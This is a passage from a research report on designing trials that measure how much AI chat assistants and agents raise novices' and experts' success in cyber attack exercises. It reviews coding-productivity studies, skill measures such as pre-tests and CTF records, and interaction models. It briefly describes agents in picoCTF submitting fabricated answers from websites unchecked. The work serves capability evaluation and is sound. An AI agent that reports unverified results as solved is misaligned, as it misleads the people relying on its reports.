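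A bigger difference from cyber trials is the range of skill. The least skilled support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study still did the job every day. Boston Consulting Group accepts only about 1 per cent of applicants, and its consultants completed 82 per cent of the shoe tasks without AI. In these studies, "less skilled" means worse at a job the person can already do. A security novice may be unable to solve a single challenge alone or to tell a sensible suggestion from a useless one. The office studies are therefore a better guide to differences between junior and senior security professionals than between novices and experts.

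Finally, the chat assistants in the support and writing studies did more of the work than a chat assistant does in an attack exercise. A suggested reply or a draft press release needs only a few changes before the user can send it. A novice hacker with a chat assistant gets only advice, and so is closer to the Kenyan business owners, who had to put advice into practice themselves. An agent delivers something closer to finished work, so the levelling among support workers may be a better guide to results with agents than with chat assistants, as long as the agent is reliable enough that its operator seldom has to find its mistakes.

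## What do coding studies find as assistants become agents?

Programming is the closest civilian comparison to an attack exercise, because developers also hand agents technical work with many steps and then have to check it. A coding agent reads and edits a project's files, runs tests and tries again when something fails. *Sharp Tools* (2025), a study of 19 open-source developers who used agents on real problems, notes that developers can set broad goals instead of giving detailed instructions. But following what the agent did and why can take more mental effort.

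Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that autonomous AI favours the most knowledgeable people, which would mean that experts gained relatively more as coding tools became agents. Early trials showed signs of larger gains for less experienced developers, and results in some later studies favour experienced ones. But the later studies also looked at different people and outcomes, and the one that applies a single method to several generations of tools finds no shift towards experts.

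### Autocomplete tools

The first widely used AI coding tools were autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the developer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested one of them, GitHub Copilot, in May and June 2022 for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server, gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot, and paid people more for finishing sooner. In each group, 35 people finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 56 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 89).

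Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more. Each additional year of professional experience was associated with saving about 8 fewer minutes, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.06). But programmers who coded more hours a day also gained more, by about 12 minutes for each extra hour (p = 0.02). If years of experience and daily practice both indicate skill, the two results conflict. Neither is strong evidence, because only 70 programmers finished and the analysis included eight characteristics.

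A later randomised trial also found a link with daily practice. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task. They estimated that three AI features cut the time it took by about 21 per cent, with a wide confidence interval. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI.

The largest randomised evidence comes from experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before the others. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers. Using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers can review before they are added to a project) by 26 per cent. The standard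 error was 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent.

Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. This is skill levelling, but Cui and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Only Microsoft supplied data on job level and time at the company, and a recent hire may have programmed for decades elsewhere. Only 8.5 per cent of the Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and the company later ended the experiment early because developers in the control group were asking for access.

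### Experienced developers on familiar projects

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

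The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39). An error this large is a reason to distrust studies in which people estimate their own gains. METR (2026) still used self-reports for a survey it published in May, because they are cheap, but named respondents' difficulty with complex quantitative questions as the most severe problem.

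This trial had no novices to compare with the experts, though it is sometimes used as evidence that AI doesn't help experts. The developers also had the advantage of knowing the particular code they were working on, while expert attackers often have general security skill but no experience of the target.

The slowdown finding is also out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, by which time more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18 per cent less time when AI was allowed (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new participants took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither difference is statistically significant, but METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, and by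 more than the trial measured.

The measured gain is probably smaller than the true gain because developers could avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without it. A participant in the first trial had also withheld tasks, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had not submitted those that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

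In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25 per cent of the total time. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be only 8 per cent.

METR's time measurements were also unreliable for people who used several agents at once or did other work while an agent ran. These may be the people who are best at using agents. METR believes it is missing data on the most active users of AI, so the trial provides little evidence of how much being highly skilled with AI helps. In an attack exercise, researchers set the tasks, so participants can't withhold them, but people who dislike working without AI can still decline to take part.

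### Experience and the use of agents

No randomised coding trial described here compares novices with experts when both use agents. The evidence on who benefits from agents comes from studies of people or companies that chose to use them.

Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of people who used Cursor's agent. Cursor reports that companies merged 39 per cent more pull requests after its agent became the default. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of the study, explains that this estimate compares 24 organisations that had access with 8 that did not. It also reports that an extra 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6 per cent higher rate of accepting the agent's code. With autocomplete, less experienced developers were more likely to accept suggestions.

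This reversal is the most direct evidence that agents suit experienced people better than autocomplete did. Experienced developers also seem to direct agents differently. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that they were more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation than for code. This may give them better code, so they accept more of it. But acceptance rates don't measure uplift, and a high rate could also mean that people check less carefully or give the agent easier work.

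The developers who use AI most do not necessarily gain the most from it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in 80 million contributions to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Newer GitHub users used AI more than veterans did. But according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the version of this study published in *Science* found that the gains went mostly to experienced developers.

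Daniotti and colleagues found larger gains from AI among experienced developers, but this is poor evidence that agents shifted the benefit towards experts. The 2025 version of their study covers contributions from 2018 to 2024, and coding agents spread mainly from 2025. Experienced developers may therefore have gained more even from the older tools, which conflicts with the randomised results of Cui and colleagues. One possible reason for the conflict is that Daniotti and colleagues observed people who chose when to use AI, and experienced developers may choose better.

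In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Claude's developer Anthropic (2026) studied users' experience with AI instead of their experience with code. People who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. According to PPC Land, the report compared people who had used Claude for at least six months with newer users, based on conversations from one week in February. The Decoder reports that the longer-term users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or about 4 points after adjustment for differences such as task, model and country. Claude judged each conversation's success from its transcript.

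Practice may have made these users better at using AI. But early adopters may have been more capable from the start, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, leaving the successful ones. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), Anthropic discusses all three explanations. The analysis also covers many uses besides coding and does not compare users with people working without AI.

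Two other studies disagree about how much practice matters. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output kept rising as they used AI more, but it could not separate the effect of practice from that of improvements in the models over the same months. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The gain first fell and levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models explain most of the later increase. If so, when an operator improves over months of practice with agents, much of that improvement may come from better agents.

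### One method across three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work on a task alone until a developer reviews the result. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who were also using AI without being detected, but developers still chose whether to adopt the tools.

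They measured output in commits (saved sets of related code changes) and divided developers into four groups by how active they had been before. The table shows how much output had increased 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of earlier output. The last row counts only commits written by the agents.

| Tool | Least active quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most active quarter |
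|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 85% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| Supervised agents | 217% | 113% | 79% | 62% |
| Agents working alone | 105% | 35% | 17% | 7% |

The least active developers had the largest percentage gains from every generation of tools, including agents, but the most active developers gained far more commits. With supervised agents, a 217 per cent increase on an average of 0.4 commits a week is about one extra commit, while a 62 per cent increase on 20.7 is about 13. These figures are rough because developers within each group differ, but the difference is large enough that agents appear to narrow the gap between developers when gains are measured in percentages and widen it when they are measured in commits.

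Activity is also a doubtful measure of skill. An expert who works mainly on private code would look inactive in the public data, while someone who makes many small commits would look very active. The two tools also had different groups of adopters, even though the method was the same. Autocomplete adopters had averaged about 18 commits a week before adoption, and agent adopters about 6.

### Seniority in one company

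He and colleagues had better information on job level. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without a usage limit, mainly Cursor at first and then Claude Code. Average output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues link only part of this rise to AI, with a main estimate of a 46 per cent increase.

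In a simpler model, pull requests rose after adoption by 27 per cent for engineers at the lowest level, 42 per cent for senior engineers, and, at the two levels above them, 39 per cent for staff engineers and 38 per cent for principal engineers. The differences between these levels were not statistically significant, but there were only 16 principal engineers, so the study could have missed a real one. Managers' output rose by 86 per cent, but this may be because many of them had written little code before.

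The average gain was 42 per cent in the simpler model but fell to 22 per cent when He and colleagues compared developers only within the same calendar month. The figures by job level lack this stricter control, so they may be too high.

A project's age made a clearer difference than the developer's seniority. Output rose by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects. An experienced developer who mostly maintains old code could gain less than a junior colleague on a new project, even if both would gain equally on the same task.

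### More code and finished software

Large gains in code do not necessarily produce equally large gains in finished software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180 per cent but releases, the packaged versions made available to users, by only 30 per cent. Supervised agents alone increased lines of code changed by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not.

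Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on input from the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, so extra input replaces effort poorly. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent.

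Review was the limiting stage at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss many defects.

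Review also affects comparisons by skill. Cui and colleagues note that the reviewer is often a more senior developer. A junior developer's completed pull request may therefore depend on an expert's judgement, but the expert gets no credit in the count. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that AI-assisted pull requests from developers with little ownership of a project's code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. Counts of merged work can thus overstate how much newcomers gain.

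### Did the pattern move towards experts?

The studies differ in more than the tools they cover.

| Study | AI tools | How people got AI | Measure of skill | Result by skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete | At random | Years of coding | Less experienced gained more, but possibly by chance |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | At random | Job level, time at company | Junior developers and recent hires gained more |
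| Becker and colleagues | Early-2025 tools | At random, by task | None, since all were experienced | No comparison |
| METR follow-up | Newer tools, including agents | At random, by task | None, since all were experienced | No comparison |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Mostly before agents | By choice | Experience | Experienced developers gained more |
| Sarkar | Agents | By choice | Years of work | Experienced developers accepted more code |
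| Anthropic | Claude, for all uses | By choice | Time using Claude | Longer-term users succeeded more often |
| Demirer and colleagues | All three generations | By choice | Earlier activity | Less active gained more in per cent |
| He and colleagues | Mostly agents | By choice | Job level | No clear difference among engineers |

The table doesn't show that the larger gains shifted to experts as assistants became agents. The randomised comparisons by experience all tested autocomplete, while those for agents are observational. The measure of skill also changed, from years of coding or time at a company to years of work or time using Claude, and the outcomes changed from time and completed work to accepted code and successful conversations. Any of these differences could make experts appear to gain more, even if the change in tools had no effect.

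The reversal in acceptance rates that Sarkar found is the best evidence of a real change, because it fits the idea that agents need more direction. Demirer and colleagues found that less active developers gained more in percentage terms from all three generations, which is the best evidence against a change. Both findings could be correct if experienced developers direct agents better but have less room to improve. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people of known skill to autocomplete, an agent or no AI, and give them all the same tasks.

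In attack exercises, the lack of a reviewer may matter more than the difference between autocomplete and agents. Junior developers in a company can rely on colleagues and automated tests to catch an agent's mistakes. A novice attacking a system alone has only the agent and the system's responses, so junior developers' gains may overstate what the novice would gain from an equally capable agent.

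## How should a cyber trial measure an operator's skill?

The best way to measure security skill in a trial is to give participants a hacking test without AI before anyone gets access to the AI system. Researchers should also test how well participants use AI, because this separate skill can itself change uplift. Job titles and competition results are easier to collect, but they reflect many things besides skill.

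### Why "novice" and "expert" are not comparable

There is no standard boundary between novices and experts, so each research team draws its own. Meta sorted employees by their experience of offensive security, while Aguirre and colleagues compared novices with "technical participants". *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports red-team experiments in which skilled participants attacked a practice network. Applicants' results on a skills test determined whether they could take part and whether they joined the "open" or the "expert" division. In the later rounds, 30 of 103 people failed the test. Even participants in the less skilled "open" division had therefore passed a security test, and they might count as experts in a trial whose novices had never attacked a system.

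Two trials can get opposite results, each correct for the people tested, if they define novices and experts differently. Suppose that AI raises success by 5 percentage points for complete beginners, 25 for security students and 10 for professionals. A trial with beginners as novices and students as experts would find expert amplification, while a trial with students as novices and professionals as experts would find skill levelling.

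### Five measures of security skill

| Measure | What it captures | How it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Experience, specialism and confidence | People misjudge themselves and use different standards | A few minutes per person |
| Job history | Length and type of paid work | Titles vary, and many security jobs involve no attacking | A few minutes, or more if researchers check it |
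| Certificates | A pass in a known exam on a known date | Some exams test knowledge more than practice, and many skilled people never take one | Very little, because someone else has paid for the exam |
| Competition record | Success at challenges like those in many trials | Results often belong to teams, and AI may have done the work | Very little if the results are public |
| Unaided pre-test | Performance on chosen tasks under known conditions | It covers few tasks, and people can have a bad day or cheat | An hour or more per person, plus writing and supervision |

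Errors in self-reports may also depend on skill. Caplin and colleagues found that people with low ability tended to be worse at judging their own accuracy. If novices overrate themselves more than experts do, self-reports will make the groups look more alike than they are. Questions about specific experience, such as how many CTFs someone has solved alone in the past year, leave less room for overrating than a rating out of ten does.

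Job history can be a misleading measure of skill. Cui and colleagues faced this problem with programmers, since a recent hire may have decades of experience elsewhere. In security, the type of work also matters, because someone who has monitored a company's network for ten years may never have broken into one. Job history would also miss the skill of a teenager who has no job but has solved hundreds of hacking challenges.

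A certificate means the same thing in every study that records it, which is an advantage over a job title. But it only separates people who passed from those who didn't, and it gives little information about how much their skill has changed since the exam.

Only the pre-test directly measures what a person can do without AI.

### Why a recent competition record may not show unaided skill

Until a few years ago, a good capture-the-flag (CTF) record was reasonable evidence of skill. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of results from picoCTF, an online competition that Carnegie Mellon's CyLab runs for students and independent learners. picoCTF had 14,286 participants in 2026.

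| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

In 2026 all the top 50 teams solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. The median time before someone first solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge that year, compared with 20 to 26 per cent in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

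CyLab can't see whether participants use AI, so Kearns and colleagues had to infer the cause. They argue that the challenges had not become easier. They also reject leaked answers as an explanation, because teams solved new challenges as soon as the competition opened.

Their argument that the field had not become more talented is weaker. Among people who returned for a second competition after 2023, only 41 per cent improved their percentile rank, compared with 84 per cent of those who returned before AI tools were widely available. Kearns and colleagues reason that a more talented field would have improved uniformly. But percentile rank is relative, so strong newcomers would push returning competitors down whether or not AI had helped anyone. For the same reason, the 41 per cent figure is poor evidence that AI has stopped people from learning.

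AI is still the most plausible main cause, because differences in who signed up would not easily explain such a large and sudden change. AI agents could also already do this kind of work. Kearns and colleagues report that five of eight AI-agent teams solved 19 of 20 challenges in a Hack The Box competition in April 2025.

A trial that identifies experts by their 2026 ranking could therefore recruit people who are good only with AI. They would do badly without AI and well with it, so the trial would report a large uplift for "experts". Results from before 2023 largely avoid this problem, but they are old, and people who have learned since then don't have any.

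### Separating security skill from AI-use skill

Some picoCTF participants had enough AI-use skill to start an agent but not enough to supervise it. Their agents found fabricated strings on websites that claimed to hold the answers and submitted them without checking, and the participants did not notice. A number of these participants contacted CyLab, some to contest their disqualification.

If a trial records only security skill, researchers can mistake the effect of AI-use skill for an effect of security skill. In the following invented example, security novices and experts alike gain 10 percentage points from AI if they use it badly and 30 if they use it well.

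| | Use AI badly | Use AI well | Average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 novices | 80 people, +10 points | 20 people, +30 points | +14 points |
| 100 experts | 20 people, +10 points | 80 people, +30 points | +26 points |

Researchers who knew only who was a novice and who was an expert would see the last column. They would report an interaction of +12 points, which is expert amplification. But novices and experts who use AI equally well gain exactly the same. The whole difference arises because more of the experts use AI well:

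apparent interaction = (0.8 − 0.2) × (30 − 10) = 12 points

If the novices were students who used AI every day and the experts rarely used it, the shares could be reversed and the trial would show the same amount of skill levelling.

Randomly assigning AI access doesn't solve this problem, because it does nothing to make novices and experts similar to each other.

The 12-point figure is correct for these 200 people, but predictions depend on what explains it. If AI-use skill is the cause, novices could reach an uplift of 30 points after some months of practice with AI. If security skill were the cause, they would first have to become security experts, which takes much longer.

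### Estimating the two abilities separately

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) shows that researchers can measure the two abilities separately. It analyses data on 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without AI assistance. The AI was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Their method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions that person happened to get. In a simplified version with two abilities, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

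working alone: *θ* − *b*

working with AI: *κ* − *b*

Here *θ* is the person's ability alone, *κ* is their ability with AI, and *b* is the difficulty of the task. Riedl and Weidmann found that *θ* and *κ* were distinct, so knowing a person's *θ* is not enough to predict their *κ*. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that separating the two abilities improved a measure of how well the model predicts new answers by 50.9, about five times the standard error of 10.2.

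GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the weaker model raised it by 23. People with high solo ability still did best with AI, but people with lower ability gained most, an effect called skill levelling. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were better at perspective-taking, meaning inferring and adapting to others' perspectives, did better with AI but not when they worked alone. Each person's perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment, which affected the quality of the AI's responses. A test of AI use therefore needs several tasks, since a person's perspective-taking may be unusually good or bad in a single exchange.

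These results come from reasoning tasks, not attack exercises with agents. An operator supervising an agent may have to find one false claim in a long record of its actions, which is a different task from getting a good answer in a conversation. Cyber researchers can use the same method but need their own tasks.

### Present skill and skill after practice

AI-use skill can also change a lot between trials. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Another pointed out that even if a study were repeated with the same people six months later, the results would be hard to compare because the participants would have become more familiar with AI.

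This makes it hard to estimate how much people will gain after years of practice, and most experiments are not designed to measure that. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn, such as through practice or feedback. Such experiments may understate what experienced users could achieve.

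A trial can get closer to an answer by comparing participants who already use AI well with those who don't. But these groups may differ in other ways, such as general ability. Researchers can avoid this problem by training randomly chosen participants to use AI, though a few hours of training can't replace years of practice. Training can also fail, as an introduction to prompting did when Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested participants on a business case.

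The practitioners suggested several ways to deal with differences in AI-use skill. Researchers can admit only proficient AI users, but then they learn nothing about beginners. They can train everyone, but then they estimate uplift for trained users, who may be unlike most people with access to the system. They can also divide participants by previous AI experience before random assignment, so that the groups with and without AI have a similar mix, or adjust for AI-use skill in the analysis. The last two methods keep the full range of users but require a good measure of AI-use skill.

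### The cost of experts and the value of testing them

Skilled participants are scarce and expensive. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment notice for a Stanford University security study, offers experts a flat $2,000 for about ten hours. At that rate, 50 experts would cost $100,000, not including staff, computing or novice participants.

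Many applicants also never complete a trial. Beltz and colleagues attracted 238 interested people for the second and third rounds of their experiments. Of these, 103 took the skills test, 73 passed and 42 completed the exercise, which lasted two eight-hour days.

The skills test did predict performance. Among the 61 participants across all three rounds, those in the expert division got further into the network than those in the open division (p = 0.04). But most participants never got past the second of 12 levels. This is a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails. It makes differences in skill difficult to see, which limits the usefulness of a test that selects skilled people.

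The experiments tested decoys, such as fake administrator accounts, not AI. They are still relevant because the decoys' effect on where participants directed their commands differed between the two divisions, which means it varied with tested skill. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison's because the groups with and without decoys took part at different times.

*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney et al., 2025) analysed 33 of the participants and concluded that expertise did not predict which attack techniques people used (p = 0.58), while psychological traits such as reflective thinking did. But the model let the effect of each trait vary by technique, while expertise could only raise or lower use of all techniques together, so it could not detect experts using more of one technique and less of another. Everyone had also passed the skills test, which narrowed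 the range of skill. The result is therefore poor evidence that security skill has no effect on how people attack.

Researchers could use the same experiments to check measures of skill that are easier to collect. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes data that are available for research and include both participants' accounts of their own background and records of what they did.

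### A protocol for testing both skills

The following protocol puts these points together. The times are suggestions, and researchers should try out the tasks on a few people first.

1. Write new tasks for the tests and keep them separate from those in the main exercise. They should require similar security skills, but nobody should be able to reuse an answer. Some should be easy enough for a beginner and others hard enough to challenge a professional.

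2. Give everyone a 90-minute test of security skill without AI. Eight to ten short tasks, with credit for partial progress, reveal more than one long task on which most people get stuck. Participants should work under supervision, on computers that block AI services.

3. Give everyone a 45-minute test of AI use, with the same kind of system as in the main exercise. The tasks should need little security knowledge, such as finding errors in a set of business records. One could include an agent's false report of success, and another a run that has gone down the wrong path. Researchers can then score how well participants set a goal, detect the error and recover from it. A few similar tasks without AI would help to separate AI-use skill from general ability, as in Riedl and Weidmann's method.

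4. Assign AI access at random only after both tests, because access can itself change skill, as it apparently did for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' support workers. Researchers can first group people with similar scores on both tests and then randomise within each group, so that those with and without AI start out alike.

5. Keep both scores as numbers in the analysis. If researchers call everyone above 50 out of 100 an expert, they treat scores of 49 and 51 as different and scores of 51 and 99 as the same. They should also report how consistent the scores are from task to task, since noisy scores can bias the estimated interaction.

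At the hourly rate implied by Trinity's offer, two and a quarter hours of testing would cost $450 per expert, or $22,500 for 50 experts. Researchers can recover some of this cost by testing more people than they need and inviting only some of them to the longer main exercise. They could choose participants from across the range of both scores, including experts who use AI badly and novices who use it well. A trial needs enough of these people to separate the effects of the two skills, but ordinary recruitment may find very few.

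## How is an effect that varies with skill estimated?

Researchers can estimate how uplift varies with skill by fitting one statistical model to everyone in a trial, with an interaction term for AI access and skill. The result depends on whether they measure gains in percentage points, ratios or odds. Estimating an interaction as precisely as an average effect also takes about four times as many people.

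### The design

Researchers test every participant's security skill and AI-use skill before anyone gets AI access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations that still need testing in practice, names AI literacy and expertise in the field as the characteristics most likely to change AI's effect. Even a good pre-test is imprecise. In Beltz and colleagues' network experiments, pre-test scores correlated at only 0.34 with later progress, according to *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies*.

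Researchers then divide people into skill groups and randomise AI access within each group. For trials with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend randomising in blocks. For example, in a block of four people with similar scores, two get access and two do not. Within each skill group, the difference in success rates between people with and without access estimates the group's uplift, because access was random.

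Each person should attempt several tasks, from easy to very hard. AI may not help novices with a task far beyond them, and experts may not need it for an easy one, so a range of tasks shows where each group's gains begin and end. Separate tasks work better than one long attack chain, because only people who pass the early steps of a chain attempt the later ones. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, so completion rates for those chains could show very little about differences by skill.

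A trial of agents also needs a stand-alone agent condition, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with a fixed prompt, the same tools and the same time limit, but no operator. This measures *a* in the rescue model, the chance that the agent succeeds alone. Rearranging that model's formula then gives the share of failing runs that operators rescue:

*r* = (success with the agent − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

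Suppose the agent alone solves 30 per cent of the tasks, novices with the agent solve 33 per cent and experts with it solve 58 per cent. Novices then rescue about 4 per cent of the runs that would have failed, and experts rescue 40 per cent. These are net figures, since operators can also spoil runs that would have succeeded, and *r* is negative if they spoil more than they rescue. Without the agent-only condition, researchers couldn't tell how much of the novices' success the agent would have achieved alone.

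In a precedent from biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and AI models working alone. In cyber, Sperisen and colleagues gave an agent the challenges from an earlier human trial, but the agent was newer than the chat assistants in that trial, and no participants worked with it.

Researchers should run the agent many times on each task because its results vary. They should do these runs in the same weeks as the human trial because the model may change. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, apparently after an update.

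Because researchers do not randomise skill, the interaction does not prove that training would change the uplift from AI. For example, if experts gain more because they are more patient, a hacking course might not raise novices' uplift. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the course as well, giving some novices AI access, some the course, some both and some neither. Even without such a trial, they can use the interaction to estimate which of today's attackers would benefit most from AI.

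### The interaction model

The usual model for a task that people either solve or fail is

logit Pr(success) = *α* + *βT* + *γS* + *δTS* + operator effect + task effect

The logit is the log-odds of success. *T* is 1 for people with AI access and 0 for people without it. *S* is the pre-test score, measured in standard deviations from the average participant's score. The values in the table are invented.

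| Term | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | Log-odds of success for a person of average skill, without AI, on an average task | −1.5 |
| *β* | Effect of AI access on the log-odds at average skill | 1.4 |
| *γ* | Effect of one extra unit of skill, without AI | 1.0 |
| *δ* | Change in the effect of AI for each extra unit of skill | −0.3 |
| Operator effect | How much better or worse a person does than their score predicts | 0 for a typical person |
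| Task effect | How much easier or harder a task is than average | +3 if easy, −3 if very hard |

*T* stands for access, so it is 1 even for people who had the AI system and never used it. Excluding these people would undo the randomisation, because people who ignore AI may differ in skill from those who use it. The operator effect is necessary because one person's attempts resemble each other. 100 people who each attempt eight tasks therefore provide less information than 800 people who attempt one each.

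The coefficients are hard to interpret, so researchers should convert them into success rates. If *x* is the right-hand side of the model, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). A novice one standard deviation below average has *S* = −1, so on an average task *x* is −2.5 without AI and −0.8 with it. AI raises the novice's chance of success from 8 to 31 per cent, an uplift of 23 percentage points. The next table shows the same calculation for each type of task, with an expert at *S* = 1.

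| Task | Novice, without → with AI | Novice uplift | Expert, without → with AI | Expert uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62% → 90% | +28 points | 92% → 97% | +5 points |
| Average | 8% → 31% | +23 points | 38% → 65% | +27 points |
| Very hard | 0.4% → 2% | +2 points | 3% → 8% | +5 points |

Because *δ* is negative, AI multiplies the novice's odds by more than the expert's, 5.5 against 3.0. But the expert gains more percentage points on the average task and the very hard one. The novice's mean gain over all three tasks is larger, 18 points against 12. Without the easy task, the expert's mean gain would be larger, 16 points against 13. A trial should therefore report uplift for each level of difficulty as well as overall.

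Researchers should also report an interval for each uplift. They can draw several thousand sets of coefficients that are consistent with the data, calculate the uplift from each set, and report the range of the middle 95 per cent. If they subtract the novice's uplift from the expert's within each set, they can get an interval for the interaction in percentage points the same way. To estimate the uplift for a whole skill group instead of one typical person, they should also average over the spread of operator effects.

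With a single *δ*, the log-odds effect of AI can only rise or fall steadily with skill, so the model could miss a pattern in which security students gain more than both beginners and professionals. Researchers can check for this by adding *S*<sup>2</sup> and its interaction with *T* to the model, or by plotting uplift for several skill groups.

### Equal odds ratios and unequal gains

Even when *δ* is zero, novices and experts can gain very different amounts. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by 4. A novice with a 5 per cent chance of success has odds of 1 to 19. With AI these become 4 to 19, a 17.4 per cent chance. An expert with a 50 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

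| Measure of gain | Novice, 5% → 17.4% | Expert, 50% → 80% | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +12.4 | +30 | Expert |
| Ratio of success rates | 3.5 | 1.6 | Novice |
| Odds ratio | 4 | 4 | Neither |

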